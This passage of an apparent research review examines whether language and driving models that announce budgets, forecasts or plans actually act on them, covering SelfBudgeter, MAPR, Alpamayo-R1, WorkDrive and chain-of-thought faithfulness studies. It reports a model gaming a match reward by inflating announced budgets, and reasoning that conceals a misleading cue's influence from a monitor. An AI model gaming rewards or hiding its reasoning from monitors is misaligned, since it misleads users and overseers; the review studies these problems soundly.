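Adding the match score without the budget penalty made GSM8K solutions 71% longer and slightly less accurate, as we would expect if the model were padding easy problems. The tolerance schedule could have caused this, if this run used it. While the tolerance is loose, a correct solution scores higher if the announced budget is large, and without the penalty nothing limits the budget. When the tolerance tightens, the model has to lower its announcements or lengthen its solutions. Li and colleagues did not examine the extra 900 tokens, some of which may have been useful work on problems the model found difficult.

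With both parts in place, solutions no longer grew longer, and SelfBudgeter's were the shortest in the table on all three tests. The accuracy differences on AIME 2025 are hard to interpret. The exam has 30 problems and the figures average three runs, so the gap between 15.6% and 21.1% is five correct answers out of 90.

Li and colleagues also saw the model exploit the match score. With the tolerance fixed at 0.5, the model first learned to match its budgets to its solutions, then began to inflate the budgets. A correct solution of 600 tokens scores 0.75 with a budget of 600 and 1.0 with a budget of 1,200, so the model gains by announcing twice what it needs. The budget penalty applies only when the budget exceeds the starting model's length. The trained model writes far less than that, so it has room to inflate its budgets without penalty. A user who treats the budget as an estimate of waiting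 time gets a less accurate estimate from the higher-scoring budget.

With a tight tolerance, the budget instead collapsed quickly to the length of the response, before the model had learned how much reasoning a problem needed. With the tolerance fixed at 0.2, GSM8K solutions averaged 709 tokens, compared with 1,232 under the falling schedule, and accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped to 10%. This version had an incentive to pad its solutions throughout training, yet it still wrote shorter ones. The calculation behind that incentive assumes a fixed budget, but the budget can also fall during training, and here it evidently did.

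### What the shorter solutions left out

Li and colleagues compared the GSM8K solutions of the final model, SelfBudgeter, with those of the starting model. Both models answered correctly on 381 problems where SelfBudgeter's text was less than 70% as long. In 96.06% of these, SelfBudgeter had left out conversational filler such as "Hmm, okay" and "Let me check". In the other 3.94%, it had found a more efficient method. Among the problems with shortened text that only one model answered correctly, SelfBudgeter was right on 173 and the starting model on 20.

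A penalty on large budgets could produce this pattern. The model loses 0.4 if it announces more tokens than the starting model used, and it scores well on matching only if its solution is close to the announced length. Together, these two parts of the reward work much like an ordinary length penalty. The model can shorten its solution without risking the correct answer by cutting filler such as "Hmm, okay" rather than calculations.

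On GSM8K, however, most of the filler would probably have disappeared without the match score or the penalty. Rewards for format and correctness alone shortened solutions from 2,865 tokens to 1,258, and adding the other two parts removed only another 26. A case study from the harder tests, where those two parts shortened the text a great deal, would have been more informative.

The case study also does not measure causal reliance. It classifies the text that disappeared, but does not test whether deleting or replacing the remaining text changes the answers. The appearance of text is a poor guide to whether a model relies on it, as Brauer and colleagues' experiment with strings of dots showed.

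The sample solutions that Li and colleagues print still contain plenty of text that looks unnecessary. One problem asks how long a traveller spends on a six-day bus trip and a return by car that takes half as long. SelfBudgeter works out nine days and then checks the answer three more times. Another problem describes two aquariums with equal numbers of fish, where a difference of 28 snails is twice the total number of fish. SelfBudgeter concludes that each tank holds 14 fish (the answer is 7), and its checks repeat the original mistake of treating the fish in one tank as the total. The checking didn't change the answer in either case, and it is unclear from the printed solutions whether the model wrote it to fill a budget or would have written it anyway.

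In its solution to the bus problem, the starting model first gives the answer as 12, calculates 9 several times, and then returns to 12 with the words "But to match the initial answer, we assume". It did this even though it had received no reward for matching an announcement.

### Scoring the forecast and leaving the solution alone

Kim, Jang and Yang (2026), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, train a model to forecast its own solutions without requiring the solutions to match the forecasts. In their method, MAPR, the model receives each problem in two separate prompts. It writes 16 solutions in response to one and, in response to the other, eight forecasts of how those attempts will go. The solutions earn reward only for correctness, and the model can't shape them to fit a forecast because it writes them without seeing any.

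Each forecast has three parts, and its reward is the average of their scores:

- The model predicts its pass rate, the share of attempts that will be correct, in eighths. The score is 0.01 raised to the power of the error, so an error of one eighth brings it down from 1 to 0.56.
- It predicts the length of a correct solution. The score is 1 if the prediction falls between the shortest and longest correct solutions, and 0 otherwise.
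- It lists mathematical concepts the solution will need. The score is the share of them that appear in more correct solutions than incorrect ones.

The length score is lenient. If the correct solutions range from 900 to 4,000 tokens, forecasts of 1,000 and 3,900 both get full marks. So a high score does not mean a user could rely on the forecast to estimate the waiting time.

The MAPR model's forecasts of its pass rate improved during training. At first it was as overconfident as a model trained with ordinary GRPO, which kept predicting a pass rate above 80% when its true rate was much lower. The MAPR model lowered its predictions sharply over the first 80 steps, and they then tracked its real performance. Its length forecasts started too low and rose towards the true lengths.

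MAPR also raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, from 42.5% under ordinary GRPO to 49.5% for a model with 4 billion parameters, from 51.2% to 55.7% for one with 8 billion, and from 56.8% to 60.6% for one with 14 billion. The forecasts added about 18% to the tokens generated in training, but MAPR still did better than GRPO when Kim and colleagues compared them at equal training time. The gains on logic, science and coding tests were about one percentage point or less.

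Kim and colleagues argue that better self-knowledge caused the gains. Their evidence is that, across saved versions of the model, accuracy rose more steeply with the forecast reward than with the number of training steps. That correlation would also appear if learning mathematics made the model's results easier to forecast. The comparison with GRPO is stronger evidence that the extra task helps, though it doesn't show why. The 4-billion-parameter model also lost most of the benefit when the pass-rate score was made slightly harsher, using 0.005 in place of 0.01. Its average dropped to 43.7%, close to plain GRPO, while the 8-billion-parameter model was unaffected.

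Kim and colleagues also put the predicted concepts into the solution prompt as a hint, which makes that part of the forecast something like a plan. The MAPR model's average accuracy stayed at about 55.7%. A model trained with ordinary GRPO gained almost three points when given concepts that MAPR had predicted, but the researchers had picked concepts with high scores, and those scores depend on which solutions were correct. They suggest that the MAPR model already had the information it was announcing. If so, an observer can learn something about the coming solution from the written concepts, even though writing them down doesn't help the model produce it.

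A faster variant of MAPR only partly separates predicting a solution's length from producing the solution. After 80 steps, it stops any solution that exceeds the predicted length by more than a set margin, so the prediction affects the lengths it is supposed to predict.

### The reasoning after match training

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) come closest to examining how match training affects the reasoning itself, though in their study the user sets the length. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, they trained three reasoning models with L1-Exact's reward, and separately with two methods that only encourage brevity, then tested how informative the chains of thought were.

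In the first test, other language models saw one of the trained model's answers and had to predict its answer to a similar question, with and without its chain of thought. If a is the share of correct predictions, the score is

(a with the reasoning − a without it) / (1 − a without it).

For example, if the reasoning raises correct predictions from 60% to 72%, the score is 30%. The training significantly lowered this score in 11 of 15 settings. In Olmo3-7B, L1-Exact's reward shortened the reasoning by about 70% and cut the score from 38.4% to around 21%. Matching is not the only possible cause, because one of the brevity methods also lowered the score in another model, from 32.7% to 23.0%.

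Most of the loss occurred because the trained models more often gave different answers when asked the same question again, not because text was missing. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level and named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with L1-Exact's reward and a request for 1,000 tokens, it still named glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. It predicted diabetes in about half of its answers for patients with borderline levels and a quarter for those with normal levels.

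The second test added a misleading cue to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer, and asked a monitor to tell from the reasoning whether the cue had influenced the model. Moderate budgets did little harm to the monitor's score, but a request for only 512 tokens lowered it by more than 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for all three models. For Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the reasoning ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% before training. In a similar test for flattery, where the cue was the user's opinion, the reasoning revealed the cue's influence almost as well as before, even when it was 70% shorter.

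These tests measure what a reader can learn from the reasoning, not whether the model needed it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not remove or replace any of the text, and no published study appears to have tried this with a model trained to match a budget, whether the user or the model chose the number. A researcher could try it on the versions of SelfBudgeter that Li and colleagues trained with and without the match score, cutting each solution short at successive points and comparing how early the answer stops changing. If the match score causes padding, the version trained with it should have more text after that point, especially on easy problems where the announced budget was large.

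## Training experiments in which actions must match stated reasoning

A reward for keeping to a plan has to compare the plan a model writes with what it then does. This is easiest when the action is a physical movement, because a program can measure whether a car turned left or a gripper closed.

Vision-language-action models output movements, such as a vehicle's path or the motion of a robot arm. Developers start with a model that takes in images and text and writes text, then train it on recordings of human drivers or robot demonstrations so that it can also output movements. Many of these models first write short reasoning that names a decision, such as passing some traffic cones on the right, and then output the movement.

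### How Alpamayo-R1 rewards agreement

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA describes a driving model of this kind. It takes in a record of the car's recent motion and two seconds of video from two front-facing cameras. It writes about 40 tokens of reasoning, then a six-second path of 64 points, each with an acceleration and a curvature. Writing the reasoning takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds that the model needs to plan, so most of the planning time would be wasted if the reasoning did not affect the path.

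NVIDIA first trained the model to imitate labelled recordings. Each label gives a driving decision and the things in the scene that caused it. The labellers, some human and some AI, named the decision after seeing what the driver did next, but they could cite only causes that were visible before the driver acted.

NVIDIA then trained the model with GRPO, using several rewards. The match reward works as follows:

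1. A program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle accelerate", "stop", "steer left" or "go straight".
2. It parses the reasoning to find out what the car is supposed to do.
3. It compares the two by fixed rules. The attempt earns 1 if they agree on both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't. Reasoning that names no recognisable decision also earns 0.

Because of the last rule, the model can't earn the reward with a vague plan that any path would satisfy. It could still announce something easy, such as staying in lane at a steady speed, and then do it. A separate reward discourages this by having a second AI model grade the reasoning from 0 to 5 against the reference label. The second model gives full marks only if both the decision and its causes are right.

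### Whether the words or the path changed

Suppose the stated reasoning is to pass the cones on the right, but the path goes straight ahead. Training could shift the path to the right or change the reasoning to going straight. Either change earns the match reward, just as a model can earn a length reward by adjusting either its budget or its solution. If the cones block the lane, only changing the path helps the car avoid them.

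NVIDIA compared four versions of a model with 0.5 billion parameters. In the table, path error is the average distance between the planned positions and those of the human driver.

| Training | Agreement | Reasoning grade | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.62 | 3.1 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasoning quality | 0.53 | 4.5 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for quality and match | 0.85 | 4.5 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
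| Plus rewards for quality, match and safety | 0.83 | 4.4 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the model wrote better reasoning but followed it less often. Adding the reward for matching actions to reasoning left the reasoning grade at 4.5, while path error fell from 2.19 to 1.92 metres. Path error should have stayed about the same if only the reasoning had changed, so the model probably changed its path to fit its reasoning. The quality reward kept the reasoning close to what the human driver had done, which would explain why the path also moved closer to the human's.

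NVIDIA's examples fit this account. In one, the model's stated reasoning calls for slowing down, stopping at a stop sign and then driving on. Before reinforcement learning, the planned path stops halfway and never resumes, but after training it completes the sequence. In another, the reasoning calls for following the car ahead, and training removes a lane change that the reasoning didn't mention.

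However, the grade is an average, so the words may also have changed in ways it doesn't show. NVIDIA didn't train a version with the match reward alone, and it gives no margins of error for these figures.

A car can carry out its stated decision exactly and still pass too close to a cyclist. When NVIDIA added the match reward, the rate of close encounters with other road users rose slightly, from 5.8% to 6.2%. It fell to 3.7% only with a reward for safe paths.

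High agreement in this experiment also doesn't guarantee high agreement elsewhere. When *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* tested the later model Alpamayo-1.5 on left and right turns, the car went in the stated direction in fewer than half of the scenes. That test may be harder because it leaves out the many scenes in which a car keeps going. Another possible reason is that NVIDIA applied reinforcement learning to Alpamayo-R1's path tokens, but a separate decoder generates the path on the road, and agreement learned in the tokens may not fully carry over to it.

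### A match reward with no other goal

*WorkDrive* reports the experiment that NVIDIA's comparison lacks. Agreement was the only reward, apart from a check that the output had the right format. The model, which has 8 billion parameters, drives through roadworks. After its reasoning, it names one of five manoeuvres (go straight, steer left or right, or steer sharply left or right) and draws a path of 15 points on the camera image.

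A program classifies the path by its average curvature. The attempt earns 1 if the path belongs to the named category, 0.5 if it bends in the right direction but too much or too little, and 0 otherwise. Agreement rose from 80.2% to 100%. Average path error fell from 11.01 to 10.68 pixels, and the share of paths that hit an obstacle fell from 11.49% to 7.03%.

These gains are surprising, because the reward contains no information about where the car should go. A model could earn the full reward in every scene by announcing "go straight" and drawing a straight line. The thresholds class about half of the training paths as straight, so a model that always did this would often be badly wrong. The fall in path error suggests that training didn't produce such a model, but a smaller shift towards easy manoeuvres is possible. *WorkDrive* shows how often the model confused each manoeuvre with the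 others before reinforcement learning, but doesn't give the same figures for afterwards.

The developers say that paths improve when they follow the stated manoeuvre because it is usually right. But reinforcement learning can also make a model's outputs more uniform, which alone might remove some erratic paths. The reinforcement learning stage also adjusted all of the model's parameters, whereas the earlier training stage had adjusted only a small added set. A run that rewarded only the correct format would have shown how much of the gain came from matching. The improvement seems repeatable, since path error over all 15 points fell in each of four versions, which differed in how the developers had produced the training reasoning. In the best version, though, error over the first 5 and the first 10 points rose slightly.

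Even with perfect agreement, the car's path can also differ from the stated manoeuvre or reasoning. The program averages left and right curvature, so a car that swerves left around a cone and back can count as going straight. The reward also compares the path only with the named manoeuvre, not with the reasoning before it. If the reasoning argued for moving left but the named manoeuvre was "steer right", the attempt would still earn 1 if the path bent right.

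In the earlier training stage, naming the manoeuvre seems to have reduced path error more than writing out reasoning did. Training the model to write reasoning reduced path error from 12.10 to 11.87 pixels, and adding the manoeuvre reduced it to 11.01. The developers didn't train a version that named a manoeuvre without reasoning first, so it is unclear how much the benefit of naming the manoeuvre depended on the reasoning.

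### Whether the path depends on the words

A model that sees a red light may write "stop" and plan a stop, but it might have planned the same stop without writing anything.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested this in models trained without a match reward. They built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 driving scenes with written reasoning. For each scene, GPT-4.1 was given the human driver's actual path and wrote the reasoning to explain it. They then trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different inputs and outputs. The table gives scores for three-second plans. The closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows the model's plans, and the open-loop score comes from comparing those plans with the human driver's path.

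| Version | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, with reasoning | 92.4 | 92.6 | 2.15% |
| All inputs, no reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| No images, no reasoning | 92.5 | 92.9 | 2.45% |
| With reasoning, but no motion history | 87.9 | 82.8 | 5.09% |
| With reasoning, but no history, vehicle state or navigation | 79.2 | 54.6 | 6.58% |

Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the camera images, barely changed the scores. Removing the text that gave the car's motion and route lowered the scores sharply. Song and colleagues conclude that the models plan by extrapolating from the car's current motion, and that the reasoning is a by-product.

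The first two rows show that a model can learn to score well on this test without reasoning, but not that a model trained to write reasoning ignores it. To test this, Song and colleagues replaced the decision at the end of the reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model continue to its plan. The closed-loop score fell from 92.4 to 92.2. In another test, they mirrored the car's recent sideways motion in the text input. In every case they inspected, the model wrote correct reasoning for one direction, such as a left turn, but planned a path in the other.

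If a model without images does as well on a test as one with them, the test may be a poor way to find out whether reasoning helps, because over three seconds a car mostly continues what it is already doing. NVIDIA's results suggest that reasoning helps more in difficult scenes. *Alpamayo-R1* compared two models before any reinforcement learning, one trained to write reasoning and a path and the other trained to output only a path. Each model made six predictions per scene, and NVIDIA measured the error of the best one. Reasoning lowered this error from 0.834 to 0.794 metres in ordinary scenes and from 0.994 to 0.868 metres in difficult ones. But the benefit may have come from learning to explain driving decisions, and not from the words the model writes while it drives.

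Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate positions, accurate speeds and correct format. This didn't make the plans depend on the reasoning. The closed-loop score of the model that had already learned to write reasoning fell slightly, to 91.7. They didn't test a reward for matching the path to the reasoning, which would have penalised attempts where the model wrote that it would go left but planned a path to the right.

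Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether a model rewarded for matching its actions to its stated reasoning relies on that reasoning, but they used only one scene. In *CausalDriveBench*, they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with five alternatives while the car was accelerating through a green light. One warned of a pedestrian, one called for emergency braking at a red light, and the others said to speed up, turn left or turn right. The planned path stayed the same each time. In OpenREAD, a driving model trained without such a reward, the path changed only when the researchers also hid the camera images.

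If this result holds more widely, a match reward can produce agreement without making the path depend on the text. But one scene is very little evidence, and an open road with a green light gives the model an obvious path. Oddly, replacing the reasoning still didn't change Alpamayo-1.5's path when the researchers hid both the images and the motion record, which left the replaced reasoning as the only description of the scene. Either the model ignores its reasoning completely, or the replaced text never reached the part that draws the path.

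### Whether match training damages other reasoning

Chembu and colleagues also raise the concern that a match reward might make a model worse at reasoning about anything other than its own driving. Their benchmark has 7,285 questions about causes in real driving scenes, such as which objects are affecting the car, or whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, while its parent model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly.

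In an appendix, Chembu and colleagues name the match reward as a probable cause. They argue that it ties reasoning to the paths common in training, so it penalises reasoning that doesn't support typical driving, even when that reasoning would correctly answer an unusual question. As evidence, they compare each of three driving models trained with reinforcement learning to a general-purpose model with the same language backbone.

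| Model | What training rewarded | What reinforcement learning changed | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Reasoning quality, match, path quality | Whole model | −33.7 |
| RecogDrive | Simulated driving score | Path planner only | −8.7 |
| OpenREAD | Answers to driving questions, path accuracy | Whole model | −2.3 |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the match reward. OpenREAD's reinforcement learning included answering questions about driving, which is also what the benchmark tests. That training could explain its small loss on the benchmark, regardless of how the match reward affected Alpamayo-1.5. The three models were also built from different base models and trained on different data.

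Earlier training could also account for part of the damage. In RecogDrive, reinforcement learning left the language part unchanged, so Chembu and colleagues attribute the model's entire 8.7-point loss to the preceding imitation stage. Alpamayo-1.5 also went through an imitation stage, and they didn't test a version from before reinforcement learning. Their description of Alpamayo-1.5's rewards comes from NVIDIA's paper on the earlier Alpamayo-R1.

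The proposed mechanism fits the other rewards at least as well. The quality reward pulls the reasoning towards reference explanations, and the path reward pulls the path towards what human drivers did. A match reward only compares the reasoning with the path from the same attempt, however unusual that path is.

Some of the loss may have causes other than weaker causal understanding. Alpamayo-1.5 scored below the 45.8% expected from random guessing on the benchmark. On one group of yes-or-no questions, about conspicuous but irrelevant objects, it got 16.7% right, whereas guessing would get about half right. A score that low suggests that the model favoured one answer regardless of the question, or that it often gave replies the scoring program couldn't read and counted as wrong.

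Chembu and colleagues found a further sign that training had changed Alpamayo-1.5 in an unusual way. At all four of the benchmark's question levels, its last ten layers had almost stopped changing the predicted next word, whereas OpenREAD's last layers changed it more than its parent model's did. This makes it less likely that all driving training has the same effect, but it doesn't show which part of Alpamayo-1.5's training was responsible.

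They acknowledge that they have only three cases and didn't retrain any model with a different reward. NVIDIA's four small versions of Alpamayo-R1 would allow a much better test. If the match reward causes the damage, the version rewarded for both quality and match should answer fewer causal questions correctly than the version rewarded for quality alone.

### Changing only the action

A developer can keep a model's stated reasoning fixed during training, so that any improvement in the match must come from changes in its actions. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, did this with a robot. Their model turns random noise into an arm movement, and different noise gives different movements. They froze the model and trained only a small added component that chooses the noise. One reward measured whether the movement followed the direction, rotation and gripper command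 in the text. Another used a predicted image of the result to check whether the gripper would end up where the text said.

The text used in this training came from recorded demonstrations, so the component learned to carry out reasoning that was known to be good. Zhang and colleagues report that the robot completed more tasks than comparable models and could follow reasoning from a stronger outside model in new situations. The second result is more informative than agreement between a model's own words and actions, because the robot can follow another model's text only if its movements respond to that text.

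Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, leave the model untrained on matching and check its actions as it works. Their robot model writes the steps of a task, what it has finished and what to do next. The system then proceeds as follows:

1. It generates ten candidate action sequences for the next step.
2. It runs each one in a simulator to see the outcome.
3. It gives GPT-4o the written step, an image from the start of the task and an image of the simulated outcome, and asks whether the step has succeeded.
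4. It executes the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

On familiar tasks, the robot succeeded 94% to 97% of the time. The check helped most when conditions were new. On unfamiliar combinations of tasks, going from one candidate to ten raised success by 15%. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, the robot succeeded only 45% of the time, but still did much better than with the other methods they tried.

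The check works well here because the written plans are more reliable than the actions. On familiar tasks, a model trained on the smallest dataset always wrote a correct plan, and most failures came from carrying it out badly. GPT-4o judges the outcome against the written step, so if the step is wrong, the system selects actions that carry out the mistake. The check also can't help if none of the ten candidates works, and GPT-4o sometimes misjudges the images, especially when something blocks the view.

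Selecting actions takes time and computation at every step, whereas Zhang and colleagues' robot, once trained, needs to generate only one movement. Wu and colleagues tested their method entirely in simulation, so a physical robot using it would also need a learned simulator or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings.

On the other hand, the check gives the model no incentive to write plans that are easy to keep. It also lets observers see how often the model departs from its plans, provided they look at the rejected candidates. The actions that the robot executes nearly always fit the plan because the system has filtered them.

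## Experiments that fix or change a commitment and observe the reasoning after it

A match reward can change both a model's announcement and its later work, so researchers can get clearer evidence of how one affects the other by editing the text themselves. They place an answer, decision or plan before the reasoning, or hide, swap or remove it, and observe what the model does next. None of the experiments below trained a model with a match reward, so they show only the effect of having a commitment in the context.

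### Whether a model keeps an answer it can see

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. In a second prompt, they either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". They also gave it advice from another model with a stated accuracy, then asked for a final choice. The other model was fictitious, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

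In a test with questions about cities, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When it received advice that contradicted its first answer, it changed a hidden answer in 85.0% of trials and a visible one in 39.2%. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing its first answer gave the model no new information about the city, but raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points.

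Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was copying its earlier answer without rereading the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even and presented the wrong answer as its own. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real, correct answer. The preference for a visible answer also disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model.

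An announcement can therefore make a model less likely to change course even without a reward for keeping to it. But the effect has limits, because the models also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence in response to contrary advice about 2.6 times as much as probability theory justifies. Gemma answered with a single letter, so the experiment doesn't show whether written reasoning would have made it more or less willing to change its answer.

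### Reasoning written towards a known answer

Developers often have questions with good answers but no reasoning to train on. They can show a model both the question and the answer and ask it to write the reasoning between them. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the visible answer shapes such reasoning, in three ways:

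- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the reasoning. It leaves out words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.
- Trajectory anchoring is how much the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token. The researchers take a finished piece of reasoning, measure the uncertainty (entropy) at several points with and without the answer in the context, and average the difference.
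- Probabilistic anchoring is how much the reasoning helps a model predict the answer. If the answer's average log-probability per token rises from −2 to −1.5 bits once the model has read the reasoning, the score is 0.25.

They compared four ways of asking a 4-billion-parameter model for the reasoning. The table gives their scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
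|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to conceal the answer slightly reduced the overlap in wording but increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this to how people who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer at every step to avoid revealing it.

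The scores don't show that this is the cause. The instruction may instead lead the model to write in a roundabout way that is hard to predict without knowing the answer, which would also raise trajectory anchoring. The increase was much smaller in an 8-billion-parameter model, from 49.6 to 50.8 with the plain instruction and to 50.4 with the threats. An earlier measure, based on how uncertainty varied over the text, seemed to show the same effect, but the effect largely disappeared after recalibration, and Peng and colleagues dropped the measure.

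Outlining worked better, lowering all three scores even though the model could still see the answer throughout. The model first listed its steps by type, such as planning, recalling or inferring, and described each without its result ("calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5"). It then wrote the full reasoning from this outline. A plan that omits the results seems to make the reasoning depend less on the answer, perhaps because the model can follow the outline instead.

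These measures don't distinguish a justification from a sound derivation, though. A good proof also makes its conclusion easy to predict, so it can score high on probabilistic anchoring.

A model may also favour an answer that nobody has shown it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is south of a given place and whether that place is south of the river. The correct answers must be one yes and one no. They sampled ten responses to each question and flagged a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

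1. Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. The model's answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or no by at least 5%.
3. The lean favoured the wrong answer on the question it did worse on.

The share of flagged pairs ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Some models gave a film different release dates in the two versions, so the same answer looked right both times. Others changed their argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres when asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, and correctly answered no. When asked the reverse, it argued that "south of" meant little for places on different continents, and answered no again.

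Arcuschin and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalisation, but they acknowledge that a question's wording might affect which facts the model recalls. In that case, the wrong release date would have led to the answer. As evidence against this, they cite how systematic the pattern is and probes that partly predicted the model's lean before it began reasoning. Since they did not edit the reasoning, they can't rule out that the answer depended on it.

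### Deciding before or after the reasoning

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto deliberately put the decision first. They trained driving models with 7-billion-parameter language backbones on two tasks. In one, the model is given an image from an underground car park and names a direction, such as a right turn towards the exit. In the other, it draws a path to a target on an open road.

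Think-then-act models write their reasoning before the decision, and decide-then-explain models write it afterwards. In the table, the navigation score is F1, which combines the share of the model's choices that are right with the share of the right choices it finds.

| Training | Navigation score | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 73.49 | 1.82 m |
| Think-then-act | 72.14 | 1.83 m |
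| Decide-then-explain | 74.50 | 1.80 m |

The models that reason first and those that decide first were also trained differently, so Lin and colleagues don't treat this comparison as proof of where decisions form. A model they trained on an equal mix of both orders gives better evidence, because its weights are the same whichever order it uses. It scored 71.71 on navigation when it reasoned first and 74.04 when it decided first. Deciding first also raised a robot arm's success rate from 67.1% to 69.2%. Prompting two video models to decide first, with no other change, improved their accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points on three tests.

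In decide-then-explain, the model writes its explanation after deciding, so the explanation can't influence the decision. These models still scored a point higher than models trained without reasoning, probably because learning to write explanations improved how they processed the scene. Reasoning first helps some models. It raised the navigation score of the model with the least driving training from 63.73 to 68.89. A stronger model scored 73.85 with shorter, more relevant reasoning, slightly better than with none.

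Lin and colleagues then tested whether the decision in think-then-act depended on the text before it. They replaced the reasoning in every scene with the same passage, which concluded that the car should turn right. The navigation score fell from 72.14 to 11.84. In a second test, they kept each scene's reasoning but reversed the direction words in its conclusion, and the score fell to 16.80. They argue that the second result rules out simple word matching.

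The test doesn't show whether the earlier analysis produced the conclusion, because the edit reversed exactly the words that a model would copy. In the paper's example, the edited text still cites a left-turn sign before concluding "turn right". The low score suggests that the final command follows the written conclusion even when the rest of the reasoning and the image contradict it. So in think-then-act, the model has effectively decided by the time it writes that conclusion. To test the role of the earlier analysis, the researchers would need to change it and let the model write its own conclusion.

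Replacing the reasoning had much less effect on path drawing, where the average error rose from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. This is closer to the DriveMind result, in which a planted decision barely changed the driving plan. A written decision may affect a three-token command far more than a path, because a path depends on distances and positions that the text doesn't give.

### Cutting the reasoning short

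In Lanham and colleagues' truncation test, a researcher cuts off the reasoning at successive points and makes the model answer immediately each time. Reasoning after the point where the answer stops changing is probably post-hoc.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn this test into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

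CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where the sum runs over every k from 1 to T, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. If the answer's probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is zero. If it is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second half, CIR is about 0.27 (using base-2 logarithms).

Their second metric, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether the reasoning contains enough to reach an answer. They delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another model to solve the problem twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

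Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle tasks, rewarding it for its final answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. On a matrix puzzle, for example, accuracy improved while the model's reasoning shrank to a vague plan without intermediate results. On a geometry task, the model learned to write out the calculations, and both metrics rose.

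They interpret a CIR near zero as a sign that the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason. But CIR also depends on how early the useful reasoning comes. If the answer's probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 after the first tenth of the reasoning, and the rest is double-checking, CIR is only about 0.05, even though the model needed that first tenth to settle on its answer.

A separate experiment supports their interpretation. They trained the same model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both metrics had ended below 0.15, this model was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than the one that reasoned. On tasks where either metric was high, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. So the model didn't need to write reasoning to learn the tasks where both metrics were low.

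The decline can be avoided. On eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 worked examples per task from a stronger model. After reinforcement learning, average CIR was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and SR was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Adding either metric to the reward also generally raised both, without lowering accuracy. A model could in principle earn the CIR reward just by answering badly whenever the researchers interrupt it. But SR rose too, which means another model could also get more from the text, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

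In these experiments, reasoning lost its influence even though the models had announced no plan to match. So if a model trained to keep to its plans also writes reasoning that has no effect, researchers need to compare it with a model rewarded only for correct answers before attributing this to the match reward.

### Replacing a sentence and letting the model continue

Truncation can miss the importance of a plan, because a plan such as "convert the number to decimal" may lead to the right answer long before the model can state that answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead resampled the reasoning. They had the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compared the final answers. They ignored continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of similar meaning.

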